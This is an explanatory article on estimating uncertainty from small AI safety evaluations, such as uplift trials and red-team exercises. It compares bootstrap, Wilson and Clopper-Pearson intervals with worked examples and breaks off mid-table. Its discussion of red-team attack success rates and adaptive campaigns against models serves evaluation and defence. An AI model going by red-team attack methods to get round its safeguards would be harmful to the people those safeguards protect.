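# Estimating uncertainty from a few expensive AI evaluation trials

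## What expensive trials measure and what an error bar covers

Developers and governments run trials to find out whether an AI system could help someone do harm. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. A red-team exercise tests how often people or AI agents succeed when they try to achieve a harmful or forbidden result. Both can cost so much per attempt that a judgement about safety rests on ten people, or two dozen. Statisticians can still calculate an interval from so few results, often with the bootstrap, which draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed results to see how much an estimate varies. How much to trust that interval depends partly on the calculation and partly on what the trial measured.

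### Who takes part and what gets scored

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to groups called arms. The AI arm uses the AI system, while the control arm uses an ordinary alternative, usually internet search. Because assignment is random, the arms differ in talent, patience and prior knowledge only by chance, so a gap in scores too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the AI system caused it.

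*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with a typical design. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, worked on cybersecurity challenges. Half of the participants had AI tools. The researchers recorded who completed a whole simulated attack, how far the others got, and how long it took. On the easiest attack, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, though most of the trial's estimates were statistically insignificant. Almost nobody in either arm finished the harder attacks, so there was very little to compare.

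Other trials are smaller or divide tasks among participants differently. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from outside the sciences work through many computer-based tasks over two months, while 47 others with scientific training typically did one long task each. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Four had no published sample size, and one, from the AI developer Anthropic, had eight people per condition.

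Red-team exercises vary more. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing for flaws in AI systems, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. Some exercises involve fewer than 100 red-teamers and some more than 1,000, working alone or in teams, according to the classification in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated evaluator judges successful. Exercises rarely have a control arm. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, an exercise tends to stop once harmful content appears, so nobody learns what the same people could have done with a search engine. A success rate of 30%, say, therefore describes the model under attack and doesn't measure uplift.

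### Why there are so few runs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to an account that one of the people who ran it wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four people spent more than a year on the trial, and their work included designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. Someone also has to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the models gave wrong advice.

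The same account argues that money is not the main obstacle, since one well-known biology benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI models, cost $2.9 million, and most of a trial's costs are fixed. It argues that people who can run a trial well are scarcer. That seems right but incomplete, because comparing total costs leaves out that a benchmark's owner can run it again on next month's model, while a repeat trial needs new participants. The models tested in a trial will also be out of date by the time anyone could repeat it. Four new frontier models came out while the 153 novices were in the laboratory, and when Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

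For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCT stands for randomized controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one, and asked what makes this work hard. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, so a trial with a handful of people per arm is among the smaller ones.

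The interviews identified nine difficulties, and the researchers judged only one to be specific to language models: the AI system can change during the trial without notice. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity experiment, had begun to see many more refusals from what was nominally the same model. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the trial still measures the effect of a changing product over those months. But if some participants use the old version while others use the new one, the AI arm no longer has a single treatment to compare with the control.

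It is also hard to keep the control group from using AI. In a drug trial, the control group can hardly get hold of the drug, but a control participant in an uplift study may need only a browser tab. Some teams monitor for this or hand out restricted laptops, and practitioners also suggested letting participants admit to cheating without penalty at the end. Real attackers don't volunteer, so students and professionals stand in for them, and their experience ranges from using AI every day to barely knowing how. They all know which arm they are in, and their expectations of the AI system may change how hard they try. Even a trial without these problems covers only one route to harm, so a finding of no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

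Nearly all of this concerns validity, meaning whether the trial measures the right thing and whether the result applies outside the trial. Paskov and colleagues left out the traditional heading for statistical problems because practitioners brought up how to define, identify and generalize an effect, not how to estimate it. That doesn't prove estimation is easy. The sample was 16 people, found largely by referral, with only one from an AI company, and most had worked with far more than eight participants per arm. Still, the omission suggests that an error bar doesn't cover much of what worries the people who run these trials.

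### The quantity behind the number

The estimand is the exact quantity that researchers want a trial to measure, including how failed or abandoned runs count. Small changes in it can matter more than anything in the statistics. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory work, five per arm. Each had up to two attempts at a task lasting about three days, and a laboratory test then checked the product. That gives at least three ways to count a success:

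| What counts as success | Control (of 5) | AI arm (of 5) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Product confirmed by the test | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last column is the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, performance with AI divided by performance without it. It ranges from 1.3 to 3.0 for the same ten people. If the one control participant who succeeded in the top row had failed, the ratio would have been infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the AI system has made something newly possible, but with five people per arm, one person having a bad day could produce one.

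Staff at Los Alamos also helped participants who got stuck, so every row describes novices who could get expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should aim for a rich description of how people use the AI system. That is sensible advice for a pilot of ten, but anyone who quotes "three against one" in a safety decision is using it as an estimate, so it needs an interval.

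The estimand also depends on the AI system. Half of the AI arm in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues had a model refuse a query, whereas the 153-person laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Help from a model with its guardrails on is a different quantity from help with the filters off, so even unlimited data on one would not determine the other.

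### A small invented trial

The example below uses invented scores to show the arithmetic. Sixteen people attempt a task, eight per arm, and a grader marks each result from 0 to 100.

| Arm | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 12, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 31, 37 | 24 |
| AI | 0, 30, 34, 38, 41, 44, 48, 85 | 40 |

The estimand is the difference in average score between people with the AI system and people without it, and the estimate is 40 − 24 = 16 points. The score of 0 comes from a failed run, and the grading of the 85 is in dispute.

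With sixteen other people the difference would have come out at something other than 16. The standard error says how much: it is the standard deviation of the estimate over many imagined repeats of the trial. Nobody can run those repeats, so analysts work it out from the spread within each arm. The standard deviation is 7.8 points in the control arm and 23.4 in the AI arm. Square each, divide by the eight people in the arm, add the two results and take the square root:

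√(7.8²/8 + 23.4²/8) ≈ 8.7 points.

Most of that comes from two people. The 0 and the 85 supply 94% of the squared deviations in the AI arm.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A rough interval extends two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives −1.5 to 33.5 points, anything from no uplift to more than double the control score. The factor of two assumes large samples, so it is less accurate with only eight per arm.

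A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The share of studies in which they do is the procedure's coverage. If coverage is meant to be 95% but is only 85%, the intervals are too narrow, or in the wrong place, too often. Coverage describes the procedure over many studies. The single interval from −1.5 to 33.5 either contains the true difference or doesn't, and we can't tell which from the data.

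### Three kinds of doubt

In that definition, the participants and their luck on the day change from one imagined study to the next, but the grader, model version, task and scoring rule stay the same. Intervals from the bootstrap or any other resampling method have the same limits, because they reuse results that one grader has already marked under one set of rules.

Chance variation between runs is therefore the kind of uncertainty that a resampling interval can reflect, but only to the extent that the variation appears in the results collected. More data also reduces this kind of uncertainty, though slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

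The standard error doesn't include systematic error. Suppose the grader had marked all eight control results 5 points too low. The true control mean would be 29 and the difference 11, not 16. The standard error would still be 8.7, because moving every score in an arm by the same amount doesn't change the spread, and every bootstrap sample would contain the same 5-point mistake. With 800 people per arm and the same spread, the standard error would fall below 1 point, but the interval would narrow around the wrong difference. Cheating in the control arm can also bias the difference, as can an expert who helps people when they get stuck.

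The remaining doubt comes from analysis choices, because reasonable people could have processed the same results differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave identical model outputs to eight automated evaluators that red-team researchers commonly use. For one model's 520 responses, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.5% around the lower figure and from about 5.7% to 10.3% around the higher one, so the two intervals don't overlap. Part of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm. Another part was systematic error introduced by the choice of evaluator, such as one that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

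Human coding has the same weakness. The original analysis of the 153-person trial counted 56 people in the AI arm as getting one intermediate step right, based on the materials they had asked for. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks for what they had actually used, and only 33 still qualified.

Resampling helps a little here. If a rule is mechanical, such as dropping the highest and lowest score in each arm, an analyst can reapply it to every bootstrap sample. The interval will then reflect how the rule's effect varies with the people sampled, but not the decision to use that rule over another.

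An analyst could keep both extreme scores, remove one or both, or down-weight them, which means giving them less influence on the estimate. In the invented trial, removing only the 0 raises the difference between the arms from 16 points to 21.7, while removing only the 85 lowers it to 9.6. The analyst can't tell from the scores alone why the run failed or which grader is right about the 85.

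## How the bootstrap works, and why it is overconfident with few trials

The bootstrap is a substitute for rerunning the invented trial to see whether a 0 and an 85 turn up again. Stanford statistician Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979 in *Bootstrap Methods: Another Look at the Jackknife*. The jackknife is an older technique that recalculates an estimate with one result left out at a time. The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the population. If the eight AI-arm scores fairly represent everyone who could have taken part, then fresh draws of eight from those scores should vary about as much as fresh groups of eight people would. That assumption is usually safe with thousands of participants, but it is unreliable with eight, and the interval tends to be too narrow.

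### From sixteen scores to an interval

For a trial with two arms, the basic version goes like this:

1. Draw eight scores at random from the control arm's eight, putting each score back before the next draw. Some scores will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the AI arm, separately, so that each arm keeps its eight people.
3. Subtract the control mean from the AI mean and record the difference.
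4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the recorded differences. The 95% interval runs from the value with 2.5% of them below it to the value with 2.5% above it.

This method is called the percentile bootstrap, and each set of redrawn scores is called a resample. One resample of the control arm might be 12, 20, 20, 22, 27, 31, 31 and 37, with a mean of 25. A resample of the AI arm might be 0, 0, 30, 38, 44, 44, 44 and 48, with a mean of 31. The AI resample includes the failed run twice and omits the score of 85, and the recorded difference is 6 points instead of the 16 in the real data.

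Over many resamples, the differences average 16 points. Their standard deviation, about 8.2 points, is the bootstrap standard error. The middle 95% of the differences range from about 0.3 to 32.4 points.

Each draw has a 7 in 8 chance of missing any given score, so a resample of eight draws omits that score with probability (7/8)⁸, or about 34%. The resamples without the 0 average 21.7 points and those without the 85 average 9.6, just as if an analyst had deleted the score. Other resamples contain the 0 three or four times, as if several runs had failed. About four fifths of the resamples in the bottom 2.5% contain it at least three times, so the lower end of the interval depends heavily on a single failed run. The calculation is the same whether that run failed because the participant gave up or because the laptop crashed.

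The number of resamples affects how much the interval varies from one run of the program to the next. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for AI evaluations, used 10,000 throughout. With only 1,000, the lower end of the invented trial's interval would move by about 0.7 points between runs and fall below zero roughly a third of the time, which matters if anyone plans to report that the interval excludes zero. With 100,000, the lower end settles near 0.3, but it still depends on the same sixteen scores. Eight distinct scores allow only 6,435 different resamples of an arm, so an analyst could list them all and still learn nothing about a seventeenth person.

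### Where the missing width goes

The usual textbook interval for two groups with unequal spread is Welch's t-interval. Like the rough interval, it is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The rough interval always uses a multiple of two, while Welch's takes the multiple from Student's t distribution, which depends on how much data there is. For the invented trial, Welch's interval runs from −3.9 to 35.9, about a quarter wider than the bootstrap interval.

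| Calculation | Standard error | Multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap standard error, normal multiple | 8.17 | 1.96 | 0.0 to 32.0 |
| Ordinary standard error, normal multiple | 8.74 | 1.96 | −1.1 to 33.1 |
| Ordinary standard error, Welch's multiple | 8.74 | 2.28 | −3.9 to 35.9 |

The bootstrap gives a smaller standard error because it divides by eight where the usual formula divides by seven. Scores lie closer to their own average than to the true average of the population, so the spread within a sample understates the spread in the population. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, where n is the number of people in the arm. The bootstrap omits this correction because it treats the eight scores as a complete population. Its variance is therefore (n − 1)/n times the corrected value, here 7/8, and its standard error is about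 6% too small. The shortfall in the standard error is 11% with five people per arm and half a percent with 100.

Most of the lost width comes from the multiple. Using 1.96 would be right if the analyst knew the true spread in each arm, but the standard error is itself a rough estimate. In some trials the eight people in an arm happen to score alike, which makes the standard error too small and the interval too narrow. A larger multiple compensates for this. Its size depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Two equally variable arms of eight would have 14. In the invented trial the AI arm supplies 90% of the variance, so Welch's formula gives only 8.5, and the multiple is 2.28. A percentile interval makes no such correction. When the resampled differences roughly follow a bell curve, as they do here, taking the middle 95%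 is nearly the same as using 1.96.

For the same sixteen people, the percentile interval just excludes zero and Welch's interval includes it. An analyst who treats an interval that excludes zero as evidence of uplift would therefore report uplift with the first method but not with the second.

### Studentized, BCa and smooth versions

Statisticians have known about these weaknesses for decades and have devised several repairs.

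The studentized bootstrap, also known as the bootstrap-t, tries to learn the right multiple from the data. For every resample the analyst calculates

t* = (d* − d) / se*,

where d is the observed difference, d* is the difference in the resample, and se* is the standard error worked out afresh from the resampled scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* then replace −1.96 and 1.96. They swap sides on the way: the lower end of the interval is d minus the upper percentile times the original standard error, and the upper end is d minus the lower percentile times the same standard error. In principle this restores what the t distribution supplies, and it allows for lopsided data as well. The trouble is that se* is erratic when each arm has eight scores. About one resample in ten contains neither the 0 nor the 85, and there the standard error is typically about 3.3 points instead of 8.7. Dividing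 by a number that jumps around like that can produce wild values of t*. With success-or-failure results, some resamples consist entirely of failures in both arms, the standard error is zero, and the division has no answer.

Efron's 1987 refinement, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap (BCa), keeps the sorted list of differences but changes which percentiles the analyst reads. The bias correction depends on how far the share of resampled differences below the original estimate is from half. The acceleration, calculated from the lopsidedness of the data, allows for a standard error that changes with the size of the true effect. In the invented trial, 50.7% of the resampled differences fall below the original estimate of 16, and the acceleration is 0.015. These values shift the reading from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to about the 3.1st and 98.0th, which gives an interval from about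 1 to 33. This interval is slightly further from zero than the plain version but hardly any wider, because BCa corrects for lopsidedness and the problem here is mostly that the interval is too narrow.

The smooth bootstrap adds a small random amount to every score it draws, so a resample might contain 43.1 and 45.6 instead of 44 twice. The analyst chooses how much noise to add. A common choice is a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation in the arm, because this adds back exactly the variance, s²/n, that the factor (n − 1)/n had removed. This noise is about 8 points in the AI arm, and the bootstrap standard error goes back up to 8.7. The interval still uses a multiple of the standard error near 1.96, so about three quarters of the gap to Welch's interval remains. The noise can also give the failed run an impossible score of −8.

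### When every attempt fails

Suppose a red team makes ten attempts to get a forbidden result and none succeeds. Every resample then consists of ten failures, so every resampled success rate is 0% and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The repairs don't help. The studentized version divides zero by zero, BCa picks its endpoints from resampled rates that are all zero, and the smooth version adds noise in proportion to the sample's spread, which is zero.

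An interval from 0 to 0 implies that the model will certainly resist the next attempt, which ten attempts can't establish. If the true success rate were 25%, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in 18. The Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed count, runs from 0 to about 28%.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) originally included such an interval. An AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects, and its attempts passed automated tests 38% of the time. Staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was good enough to add to the project as it stood. The bar chart published with those results showed an interval from 0 to 0. On August 13, 2025, METR replaced the chart with another kind of figure and noted that the interval had been incorrect, but gave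 no cause for the error. Both a percentile bootstrap of 15 failures and the usual formula for a proportion would give that interval.

The reviewers also checked each submission for five kinds of problem and found at least three in every submission. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission. These findings are better evidence than the count of zero, because a success rate counts a near miss and a hopeless attempt both as 0. A team that expects few successes therefore learns more from a graded score, if it sets the grading scheme beforehand.

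As the number of trials falls, the bootstrap has problems with ratios before it has problems with differences. In the Los Alamos pilot, the ratio of 3.0 for first attempts depended on a single success among the five control participants. A resample of the control arm leaves out that success with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. The ratio's denominator is then zero, and this happens often enough to make the upper end of the bootstrap interval infinite. The infinite bound reflects how little we can learn about a ratio from five people. Bowyer and colleagues met the same problem with the odds ratio, a related measure, when they compared pairs of models in simulation. Some bootstrap intervals were so wide that they had to clip them to draw the graph.

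In the extreme case, a study has no successes and its bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. With a true success rate of 10% and 15 attempts, this happens in about one study in five. A 95% bootstrap interval therefore contains the true rate at most 79% of the time in that setting, even if it does so in every study with at least one success.

### What the simulations found

Checking coverage requires a simulation. The researcher chooses the true value, generates thousands of small data sets from it, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain the true value.

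Bowyer and colleagues aimed mainly at the interval that most evaluation reports use when they give one at all. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements approximately follow a bell curve. For a success rate p from N attempts, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

The formula has two obvious defects when N is small. At 0% or 100% success, it gives an interval of zero width, just as the bootstrap does. It can also give an interval that includes impossible values. Two successes in ten trials give an interval from about −5% to 45%, although a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in published results from a 20-question test of how well language models use software tools.

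To measure how often the formula fails, they drew 100 true success rates evenly from between 0 and 1, then generated 200 data sets from each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), for 80,000 in all. At small sizes, both the formula and the percentile bootstrap fell well short of their stated coverage. Much of the shortfall comes from data sets that are all failures or all successes, because each produces an interval of zero width that misses the true rate. If true rates are spread evenly, every count from 0 to N successes is equally likely, so these data sets make up 2/(N + 1) of the total, which is half at N = 3 and 18% at N = 10. Coverage therefore can't exceed 50% with three attempts or 82% with ten, even for a 99% interval. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did much better on the same data. The paper's full title advises against using the central limit theorem with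 fewer than a few hundred data points.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports more detailed simulations. The paper is mainly about correcting for errors by AI graders, but it also compares about a dozen kinds of interval on small samples to choose defaults for a software package, evalstats. The simulated data were of three types: success or failure, with 12 true success rates from 2% to 98%; continuous scores between 0 and 1, with 14 distribution shapes, including one where 70% of scores are zero; and ratings from 1 to 5. For intervals around a single average, Arawjo generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of shape and sample size. The table gives the coverage of intervals that should achieve 95%, averaged over the shapes.

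| Data and method | 15 results | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure: percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Success or failure: studentized | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 87.5% |
| Success or failure: BCa | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Success or failure: smooth | 72.2% | 83.6% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| Success or failure: Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
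| Continuous scores: percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| Continuous scores: studentized | 88.8% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Continuous scores: BCa | 87.4% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| Continuous scores: smooth | 88.8% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Continuous scores: logit-t | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

The logit-t interval in the last row is a t-interval calculated on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit, and then converted back to the 0-to-1 scale.

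With 15 success-or-failure results, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval misses the true rate nearly a third of the time. The studentized version does worst, although it looks the most thorough. On ratings from 1 to 5, the plain bootstrap does much better, with 92.1% coverage at 15 results and 94.0% at 50.

The bootstrap's average coverage depends on which success rates are included. Seven of the 12 artificial rates were at or below 10% or at or above 90%, where samples without a single success, or without a single failure, are common. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 16.6%. Such low coverage is unsurprising, since at a true rate of 2%, about 74% of samples of 15 contain no successes. Arawjo also drew small subsets from the results of real models on large benchmarks, and treated each benchmark's overall average as the true value. In that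 test, the percentile bootstrap's coverage was 85.5% with 15 success-or-failure results and about 95% with 80, while the Wilson interval's was 96.1% with 15. The real data are the better guide for ordinary benchmarks, but the artificial data may be closer to tests of dangerous capabilities, because success at the hardest tasks is often rare, as it was in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

Arawjo separately simulated paired differences, where two systems attempt the same tasks and the analyst works with the difference in their scores on each task. For success-or-failure data, the percentile bootstrap had 62.9% coverage with 15 artificial pairs and only 88.6% with 100. On real benchmark data, it reached about 95% with 100 pairs. Coverage was much higher for continuous scores, at 91.7% with 15 pairs.

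The smooth bootstrap keeps its promised coverage for ratings and for paired differences in continuous scores, but not for single averages of continuous scores, where the paper's results show 88.8% coverage with a sample of 15. The paper nevertheless singles it out as the one variant that keeps its coverage on continuous scores and ratings in general. Even where the method works, its coverage tends to rise above 95% and doesn't settle there as the sample grows, so Arawjo doesn't recommend it as a rule of thumb either.

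The paper's general advice is to avoid bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 results. The evidence for this is strong for success-or-failure outcomes, and any statistics package can calculate a Wilson interval instead. For graded outcomes, the case is weaker above about 50 results, where the coverage shortfall is 1 to 3 percentage points. That is small compared with the biases that a poorly designed control arm or grader can introduce.

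An ordinary t-interval can also be overconfident. For single averages of continuous scores with 15 results, it covered the true value 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the percentile bootstrap. Many of the distributions in that set are strongly lopsided, and using a larger multiple of the standard error helps little when the sample has missed a long tail altogether. Welch's interval for the invented trial deserves more trust than the bootstrap interval, but its actual coverage may be below 95%.

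The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results. Arawjo describes that cutoff as loosely informed by the simulations, so it is a judgement call. It would leave the invented trial without an interval, along with the five-per-arm pilot at Los Alamos and the Anthropic trial with eight people per condition. Withholding statistics is a reasonable default for a software package, because its author can't know how people will use them. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't simply withhold them. If the report has no interval, readers will probably rely on the estimate alone, which is worse than using an interval based on few results.

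### Trials that nobody has simulated

The usual uplift study has two arms with different people in each, and Arawjo says the paper does not cover intervals for that design. When two models attempt the same task, subtracting their scores cancels much of the effect of that task being unusually easy or hard. In an uplift study, one person's bad day in the control arm isn't offset this way, because that person has no matching result in the AI arm.

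Bowyer and colleagues simulated two independent groups, though only for success-or-failure results from models. The normal formula's coverage was again far below target at small sizes. An interval based on the t distribution did better, but they rejected it as uselessly wide, arguing that its width could exceed 1 when the range from 0 to 1 covers every possible value. That is too harsh, because a difference between two success rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and an interval one unit wide still rules out half of that range. The objection does hold with three results per group, where the widths ran to several units.

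Neither paper covers graded scores from two separate arms of eight people each, with one arm three times as variable as the other. As a rough benchmark, if the scores in both arms followed a bell curve with equal spread, the undersized standard error and the undersized multiple would together cut the bootstrap's coverage from 95% to about 91%. If nearly all the spread came from one arm, coverage would be about 89%. With five people per arm, the two figures would be 88% and 85%. So with eight people per arm and bell-curve scores, the interval would miss the true value about one time in ten instead of one in twenty. That is a real defect, but much smaller than the failures seen with rare successes.

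Conditions in human trials are often not well behaved. Suppose one AI-arm run in twenty breaks down and scores 0. About two thirds of trials with eight people in that arm would contain no breakdowns, so their resamples wouldn't either. Those trials would overstate the average score and understate its spread. In the remaining third, at least one run in eight would be a breakdown, and the interval would be very wide. The invented trial, with its one failed run, looks like one of these, but eight scores are too few to tell whether breakdowns happen to one person in eight or one in fifty. The simulations also mostly treat every result as independent, so a trial in which each person makes several attempts needs a version of the bootstrap that resamples people rather than individual attempts.

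### What the bootstrap is still good for

These problems mostly disappear in larger trials with graded outcomes. The laboratory trial with 153 novices had about 75 per arm. At that size, the factor (n − 1)/n narrows the interval by less than 1%, and the normal and t multiples are nearly equal. Rare outcomes are still risky, because if only two people in an arm of 75 succeed, the bootstrap has only two successes to resample.

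The bootstrap's main attraction is that the recipe is the same for any quantity, including those with no simple formula for a standard error. One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It comes from a curve fitted to results on many tasks. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a bootstrap interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval extends about five times as far above the estimate as below it, which a symmetrical interval would have hidden. But the bootstrap can still be overconfident about such quantities when the sample is small. Bowyer and colleagues tried it on the F1 score, a measure of classification that combines false alarms with misses and has no convenient formula either, and the intervals were again too narrow at small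 sample sizes.

In very small trials, the resamples can still reveal useful things about the data. A plot of the invented trial's resampled differences, coloured by how often each resample contains the 0, would quickly show that the lower end of the interval depends on one failed run. The people running the trial could then look up what happened to that participant.

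## Exact, randomization and Bayesian methods for small samples

The bootstrap estimates chance variation entirely from the observed results, which provide little information when there are only eight or ten. Other methods add information from outside the results. For a count of successes, exact methods calculate the variation from probability theory, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In a randomized trial, randomization methods calculate it from the random assignment. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value of the estimated quantity was before the trial.

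### Intervals for a count of successes

Suppose k of n attempts succeed, so that the observed rate is p̂ = k/n. The usual formula calculates the standard error from p̂. The Wilson interval calculates a standard error from each candidate rate p instead, as √(p(1 − p)/n), and includes every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors from p̂. The endpoints are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

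For zero successes in ten trials, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/13.84, which is the 28% given in the previous section.

Wilson's method still approximates the spread of the count with a bell curve. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. With no successes in ten, the upper limit solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so

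p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 31%.

Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of studies, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Wilson intervals have coverage close to 95% on average, as the simulations in the last section showed, but it varies with the true rate. With ten attempts and a true rate just under 1.8%, coverage is only 83%, because a single success gives an interval that starts just above the true rate. This error overstates the danger, which a safety team can tolerate. An upper limit that is too low is worse. After ten attempts with no successes, Wilson's upper limit is 28%, but a model with a true rate just above that would produce this result 3.9% of the time, rather than the intended 2.5%. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the safer choice for estimating how high the rate could be.

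An analyst who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, and ten failures then give a limit of 26% instead of 31%. This one-sided limit has a handy approximation for larger samples:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized in a medical paper in 1983. A hundred clean attempts give a limit of about 3%, and 300 give about 1%. At n = 10 the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. For a two-sided interval, the 3 becomes 3.7.

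### How much a clean record proves

An upper limit tells us which rates remain plausible, but not how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches this by comparing two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at some worrying rate p, or at half that rate. If n independent tests all come back clean, the odds on the worse hypothesis shrink by the factor

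((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ.

At p = 1%, each clean test multiplies the odds by about 0.995. Kaur also considers a standard under which a model with the worrying rate should have less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The 1% row below gives the paper's figures, and the other rows use the same formulas.

| Worrying rate | Clean tests to halve the odds | Clean tests to cut the odds tenfold | Clean tests for under 5% false passes |
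|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 43 | 29 |
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 2,995 |

Ten clean attempts reduce the odds that the rate is 10% rather than 5% by less than half. The 5% significance standard also provides weaker evidence than it seems to. A model with a 1% rate would pass all 299 tests about 5% of the time, but a model with a 0.5% rate would pass them all only 22% of the time. A clean record therefore shifts the odds towards the 0.5% rate by a factor of about 4.5, which is much less than the factor of 20 that the 5% figure might suggest.

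These numbers depend on comparing the worrying rate with half of it. Kaur chose that ratio because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If the alternative were a model that never produces the harm, 230 clean tests at p = 1% would cut the odds tenfold. For the rarest harms, though, no choice of alternative would make a clean record informative enough. Even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds, relative to half the rate, once the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that developers would need other kinds of evidence for a weapons-related harm that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular one is.

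The paper's treatment of adaptive red-teaming is more useful for teams that can run only a few attempts. An expert who adjusts each prompt to the last reply has run one trial, even if it took a hundred prompts, because the prompts aren't independent. But one such campaign can provide strong evidence. Suppose it would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break the model, the odds on "unsafe" fall by a factor of nine, about as much as after 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list at a worrying rate of one in a thousand. If the campaign would break either model 90% of the time, its failure is no evidence either way.

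These success rates are illustrative. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a developer has to run the same campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe. Kaur says that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate. Without some estimate of both rates, nobody can tell how strongly a few failed campaigns suggest that a model is acceptable.

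### From three in ten to six in ten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on a simulated company network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

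| Completed | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
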